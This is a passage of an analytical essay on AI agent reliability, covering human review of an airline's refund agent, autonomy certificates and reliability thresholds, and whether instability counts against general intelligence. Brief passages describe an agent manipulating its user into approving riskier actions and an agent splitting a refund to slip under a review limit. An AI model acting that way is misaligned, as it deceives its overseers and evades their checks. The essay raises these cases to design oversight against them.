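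Neither case provides a failure rate, so they can't show whether Replit's or OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than others. But they give the airline a reason to decide what its agent must never be able to do before looking at average performance. The agent needs access only to a few internal tools and the bookings of the customer it is serving, so blocking everything else would barely reduce its usefulness. An agent that does open-ended research on the web is much harder to confine.

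### When approval becomes routine

All the savings from review are based on the assumption that the clerk catches 80% of errors. If she begins to approve requests without reading them, the airline still pays for the reviews but gets little benefit from them. In the example, reviewing the least confident fifth is worthwhile only if she catches at least 35% of the errors in it.

A better agent can make the reviewer's job harder, because after a long run of correct refunds she has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. If she reviews every request, only one in 200 contains a harmful error. Reviewing only the requests the agent is least confident about helps, because more than one in six of them contains an error of some kind.

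Feng and colleagues warn in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could take advantage of the user's inattention and gradually persuade them to approve riskier actions. They leave open how to detect or prevent this.

The airline can measure how closely the clerk is checking by adding known errors to her queue, with software that stops the payment if she approves one. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, or she may learn to spot the tests. She also needs enough time to disagree and a screen that shows the fare rule, the booking time and the agent's calculation, because she can't find a mistake from "Refund $240?" alone.

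### Autonomy certificates and minimum thresholds

The airline's customers and other companies whose software deals with its agent can't inspect the airline's tests. For such cases, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue them.

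To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent or its environment, for instance by adding a tool that edits a database, though minor changes might go through a quicker review.

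Two strengths of the proposal are that an outsider tests the agent and that the result applies only to a stated configuration. But a certificate limits an agent's independence without showing how well the agent works. An agent that asks a clerk to approve every refund could earn a certificate for a low level even if half its proposals were wrong. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none.

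Renewal would be difficult for agents built on rented models, because a provider can change a model without telling the developer. Tests also could not prove that an agent will never exceed its level. A certificate could be more useful if it listed the permissions for each action and the failure rates that the tests had ruled out, rather than a single level.

Minimum reliability thresholds, which other industries already use, would directly address how well an agent acts. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone could not establish such a rate, since it would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore also have to analyse how each part can fail and what would contain the failure.

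Nobody can yet analyse a language model in that way, but engineers can analyse the ordinary code around it. They could show that the refund tool rejects any payment above $100 that a clerk hasn't approved, whatever the model does. For the worst failures, a threshold should therefore apply to the whole system, including its permissions and caps. For common, less serious mistakes, the airline can test the agent directly.

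A threshold also gives people a reason to improve the number without improving the agent. A supplier may tune its agent to a known set of test requests, or the launch team may classify a $200 error as minor. If training rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, it might also get around a limit and avoid the clerk by splitting a $300 refund into three $100 payments.

These problems are a reason to design the measurements carefully, since an airline with no measurements would have to rely on the supplier's assurances. The airline could draw test requests from recent records after the supplier delivers the agent, and have its finance department classify the errors. It could also apply the $100 limit to the total refunded on each booking, so that splitting a refund into smaller payments wouldn't get around the limit.

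## Judging whether instability counts against general intelligence

The airline can decide who approves its refunds without settling whether its agent is intelligent. But someone who has seen an agent handle a request perfectly and then fail the same request an hour later may conclude that it can't be generally intelligent. Whether this follows depends on the definition of general intelligence, and the role of instability differs greatly among the main definitions.

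### What the definitions require

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. In their framework, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts about 1,000 times as much as a 20-bit one.

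The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. In practice, nobody can calculate a real agent's score either, because no program can compute K exactly.

V is the average reward over all the ways a run could go. An agent that always collects a reward of 0.8 has the same V as one that collects a reward of 1 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest. Variation between runs therefore does not lower V by itself.

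Instability can still matter indirectly, because some environments reward steadiness. The steady agent described earlier always fails the same two tasks in ten, while the erratic one has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If an environment picks a task at random, sets it five times and gives a reward of 1 only when all five attempts succeed, the steady agent's expected reward is 0.80 and the erratic one's is 0.33. If one success is enough to earn the reward, the steady agent's expected reward is still 0.80, but the erratic one's is almost 1. The formula includes both environments, so instability can either lower or raise an agent's score.

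Legg and Hutter also warn against judging an agent by one result. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player wins each of the first twelve notes by answering "yes", but is shot for giving the same answer to the thirteenth. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Legg and Hutter do want an intelligence test to be stable, giving a person about the same score each time. Testers can make an erratic agent's score more stable by averaging more runs.

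Morris and colleagues, whose levels of autonomy appeared earlier, also grade AI systems by performance and generality. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, a general system is "competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues put the general systems of about 2024 at "emerging", below "competent". *Defining AI Agents* adds that a general system must be able to learn new skills, and that the scheme grades what a system achieves rather than how. A percentile alone doesn't determine how to grade an agent that performs like an expert on one run and a beginner on the next. Testers could reach different levels depending on whether they grade its average performance or its worst run.

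*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, taken from a leading theory of human abilities, and weights them equally.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
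| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Most of the tests behind these scores set a pass mark, such as 85% on a set of commonsense questions, so a model can pass while still making mistakes. One item, worth one point, does test steadiness over time, by checking whether the system remembers a user's preferences and applies them consistently.

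In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that the method tests a system once and then scores it. He also objects to the equal weights, under which a complete inability to store memories lowers the score by only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the second objection. They say a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

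Other definitions include stability. A 2022 definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires "reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" (listed in Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores an agent by its worst result across the groups of tests in each family of abilities, and can limit how much the agent's performance may drop when a test changes slightly. Its bar for AGI is very high because it also requires sustained self-improvement.

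Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such disagreements reflect different values, so more data won't resolve them. For example, they cite OpenAI's definition of AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. On that definition, instability matters to the extent that it makes work less valuable. It would matter a great deal in processing refunds and much less in writing advertising slogans.

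### The exchange in *Nature*

In a February 2026 *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their criteria of breadth (abilities in several domains) and depth (strong performance within each).

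According to an article by Johnson for the university, the Comment sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers and said few people reach the third.

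In reply to critics, they argue that mistakes shouldn't disqualify machines from general intelligence, since false memories and cognitive biases don't disqualify people. They also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

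Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal with *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). They published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Marcus's website. They argue that the original concept of AGI included robustness across environments, reliable transfer to new situations and the autonomous pursuit of goals, and that current models fall short on all three. In their view, the models have no lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, are sensitive to the phrasing of prompts, and depend on people to set tasks and correct the results.

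They also argue that similar answers can come from different processes. In one study they cite, language models often gave news sources the same ratings as people did. But where the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

The two definitions the critics cite most prominently only partly support them. Legg and Hutter require success in a wide range of environments but don't separately require robustness. Their agent also doesn't need goals of its own, because the environment sets its goal through rewards. The critics' reading is fair if "autonomous" means acting without step-by-step help, but not if it means choosing one's own goals.

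The critics go too far when they also say that Hendrycks and colleagues treat robustness, dependable generalisation and resistance to systematic failure as essential criteria for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues tell evaluators to reword questions and try fresh ones, in case a model has memorised the answers, and warn that a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. These are safeguards for measuring the ten domains, not additional criteria. The definition doesn't require a model to repeat its successes, and it treats a "Self-Sustaining AI", which operates autonomously and acquires resources, as a separate concept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise reads the definition as excluding autonomous agency.

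GPT-5 fell far short of this definition, as the critics say, but only four of the 43 points it lost clearly concern reliability. Those four were for hallucination (stating false information), and most of the others were for memory, speed, vision and hearing. The loose summary is surprising because Marcus co-wrote both the definition and the reply.

Some objections to the Comment would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a vast look-up table could store a suitable answer to every possible message and would not be intelligent. Such a table would also give identical answers on every run, so stability alone doesn't prove intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known process by which a model generates text is enough to explain its behaviour, so we needn't infer intelligence. This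 argument seems too broad, because a complete account of a person's brain might also explain everything she does, and that wouldn't make her unintelligent.

### The argument from instability

Neither side in *Nature* sets out the argument from instability step by step. A version that avoids demanding perfection would have three premises:

1. A generally intelligent system performs about as stably as a competent person.
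2. Current models perform much less stably than a competent person does under comparable conditions.
3. The difference exists because the models lack an ability, not because something prevents them from showing it.

If all three premises are true, current models aren't generally intelligent. Whether the first is true depends on the definition of general intelligence and the kind of instability. The table shows how five definitions, as worded, apply to four kinds of instability.

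| Definition | Different results on identical runs | Worse results after rewording | Decline over long tasks | Failure on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Matters only if expected reward falls | Matters only if expected reward falls | Matters | Matters |
| Morris and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Matters if the tasks include long ones | Matters |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Hardly matters | Matters as a sign of memorised answers | Matters through memory | Matters |
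| *The Geometry of Benchmarks* | Unclear | Matters if the limits cover wording | Matters if the tests cover it | Matters if the tests cover it |
| Marcus's 2022 definition | Matters if worse than in people | Matters if worse than in people | Matters if worse than in people | Matters |

### Identical runs and reworded requests

Variation between identical runs is the weakest basis for arguing that a model lacks general intelligence. Thinking Machines Lab made a model give the same answer 1,000 times out of 1,000 by changing how its software adds numbers. If such variation ruled out general intelligence, this change would have removed an obstacle to it without teaching the model anything. An airline agent with the same fix would make the same refund decision every time it ran on the same case, even if the decision was wrong.

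Variation can still be evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge. If the agent grants a refund in three out of five runs of the same case, the model may have learned the refund rule only weakly. Removing the randomness would then hide the problem without fixing it.

Rewording can also expose memorisation, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a model answers 90% of a published test correctly but only 60% after testers reword the questions. If it had memorised the published answers, the 90% score didn't measure the ability being tested, and a claim of general intelligence based on that score would fail under any of the definitions. Before drawing that conclusion, testers have to check that the reworded questions are equivalent to the originals.

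In the Princeton study, rewording the tasks lowered some agents' success on GAIA much more than others'. Sensitivity to wording may therefore count against a particular model, but these results don't show that it is unavoidable in language models.

### Long tasks and new problems

Decline over long tasks counts more clearly against general intelligence. Legg and Hutter considered discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, which would have made the distant future almost irrelevant. They rejected this because, whatever the rate, some tasks require looking further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. An agent that breaks down after a day would therefore lose reward in many environments that last longer. How much this counts against current models is changing quickly because their time horizons have been growing fast.

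Hendrycks and colleagues test one cause of such decline. In some of their memory tests, a system has to recall names, faces or voices in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with external tools switched off. An agent that saves notes in a file might handle a month of airline work and still fail these tests. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", because one ability compensates for the lack of another. The airline has no reason to care whether its agent remembers that a passenger needs a wheelchair or looks it up, as long as it does so every time, but the difference might matter a great deal to somebody comparing the agent's mind with a person's.

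Failure on new problems is the most broadly relevant to judging general intelligence. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, an IBM computer that played only chess, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Deep Blue therefore scores very low on their measure of intelligence.

But an agent can fail on new problems without being unstable, since one that fails every unfamiliar request is consistent. The objection that models lack generality therefore has the broadest support among the definitions, and it doesn't depend on variation between runs.

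### Competence and performance

The third premise concerns the cause of a failure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. A native English speaker may accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" but still know the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they look longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

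Firestone gives three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. When researchers made image-recognition systems view pictures through a simulated retina, the altered pictures that fooled the systems began to fool people too.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some systems label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the same kind of labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
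- Adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but only down to a certain size. Machines seemed to lack this sharp cut-off until researchers chose patches that suited the machines.

These examples concern images, and Firestone treats whether machines see as people do as a separate question from whether they are intelligent. But a similar problem arises with language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's abilities.

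One objection is that this distinction can excuse any failure. Whenever the airline agent gets a refund wrong, its supplier can blame the prompt, the tools or the context window and insist that the agent has the competence to handle refunds.

An excuse for a failure is acceptable only if somebody can test it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers tested this by teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which his vocal tract couldn't explain. Firestone describes a similar case in which nine image-recognition networks barely did better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and none of the three kinds of adjustment seemed likely to help.

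Even a failure that survives such checks may not apply to every system of the same type. The researchers who tested the nine networks blamed the networks' design, in which information flows only forwards, with no feedback. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning.

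The airline could test its supplier's excuses in the same way. Suppose the agent misapplies the 24-hour cancellation rule and the supplier blames the format of the timestamps. The supplier should predict how much a clearer format will help before anyone tries it. If the agent still fails, the supplier can't use that excuse again. The change must also leave the problem for the agent to solve, so the supplier can show both times in the same format but can't add "this customer is within 24 hours".

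Occasional successes are harder to interpret. An agent that guesses whether to grant refunds could be right half the time without knowing the rule, so a few correct decisions are weak evidence that it is competent. A correct solution to a long and difficult problem is much better evidence, even if the agent finds it only once in 100 attempts, because luck is a far less plausible explanation.

### What a fair human comparison would need

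The second premise is about people as well as models, but most reliability studies measure only the models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts to track general intelligence lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such comparisons, evaluators can easily compare an agent's worst results with those of an imaginary clerk who never misreads a fare rule. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging a nonhuman against an inflated picture of human ability.

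The airline could make a fairer comparison by giving its agent and some trained clerks the same requests, policy and tools. Both should answer by typing, and the same graders should assess both without knowing which is which.

Repeating a request is harder with people because a clerk may remember what she did the first time, while the agent can start again with no memory of it. The airline could change the names, dates and prices and give the clerk the request again several weeks later, mixed in with other work. It would have to check that the new version was as difficult as the original, and give it to the agent too.

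Using a different clerk for each attempt wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose every clerk is completely steady but each fails on different requests, so that 80% of clerks get any given request right. The chance that five randomly chosen clerks all succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%, the same as for five runs of the erratic agent. The airline would wrongly conclude that each clerk was as erratic as the agent.

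Working conditions also matter. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that researchers can give an algorithm many trials without worrying about fatigue. A clerk's accuracy may fall towards the end of a shift, so a test with frequent breaks could overstate her consistency at work. Testing the agent without its usual notes could understate how well it handles long tasks. The airline should therefore measure both under normal working conditions, and run a separate test with matched limits if it wants to know why they differ.

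The answer also depends on which people the agent is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, while Morris and colleagues compare it with skilled adults. An agent could be steadier than a graduate on her first day at the airline but less steady than a clerk with ten years' experience, so the second premise might be true under one definition and false under the other.

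### What the results of November 2026 change

The authors of the *Nature* exchange were writing about the models of early 2026. Two results from November bear directly on their claims.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

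The other result concerns ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test appeared in March, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes these scores from ARC Prize.

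The Riemann proof makes much of what Marcus and his co-authors wrote about mathematics out of date. They discounted AI proofs of isolated Erdős problems because the models had mostly recombined existing techniques, and because some of those problems may have remained open only through neglect. The Riemann hypothesis had not been neglected. The proof also makes it hard to argue that models generally struggle with long chains of reasoning, at least where a computer can check each step. For Chen and colleagues, the proof is a good candidate for the third tier of evidence, which they had not needed for their case.

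The ARC-AGI-3 scores weaken the claim that models fail on new problems, since even the lower score is more than 70 times the best result in March. The critics' economic evidence is also dated. They cited research from 2023 to claim that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but Claude Fable 5.2 has since matched or beaten professionals on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

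Neither November result shows that models are stable from run to run. A mathematician needs only one valid proof, and Lean can reject any number of failed attempts. Claude's proof would be just as sound if it had come after 999 failures, so it is almost no evidence of consistency, though it is strong evidence of competence.

Astra scored 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in an adapted setup than in the standard one, which is a kind of instability. Firestone's distinction suggests that the standard setup may have hidden an ability the model already had. A critic could answer that the people who adapted the setup supplied part of that ability. Which explanation is right depends on what they changed. Letting the model keep a better record of its own moves would be a fair accommodation, but supplying a strategy for the puzzles would not.

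The critics' point about goals also still holds. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof doesn't show that Claude would have chosen the problem or kept working on it without a person's direction. This counts against general intelligence only if the definition requires self-chosen goals, and neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues does.

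The results have surprisingly little effect on scores under some definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues had already given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't add a point. They link ARC-AGI-3 to a one-point test of adapting to changed rules, on which GPT-5 scored zero. A model could do very well on both and still score zero for long-term memory storage. Their published scores stop at GPT-5, so someone would need to run the memory tests on Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 to see whether that gap remains.
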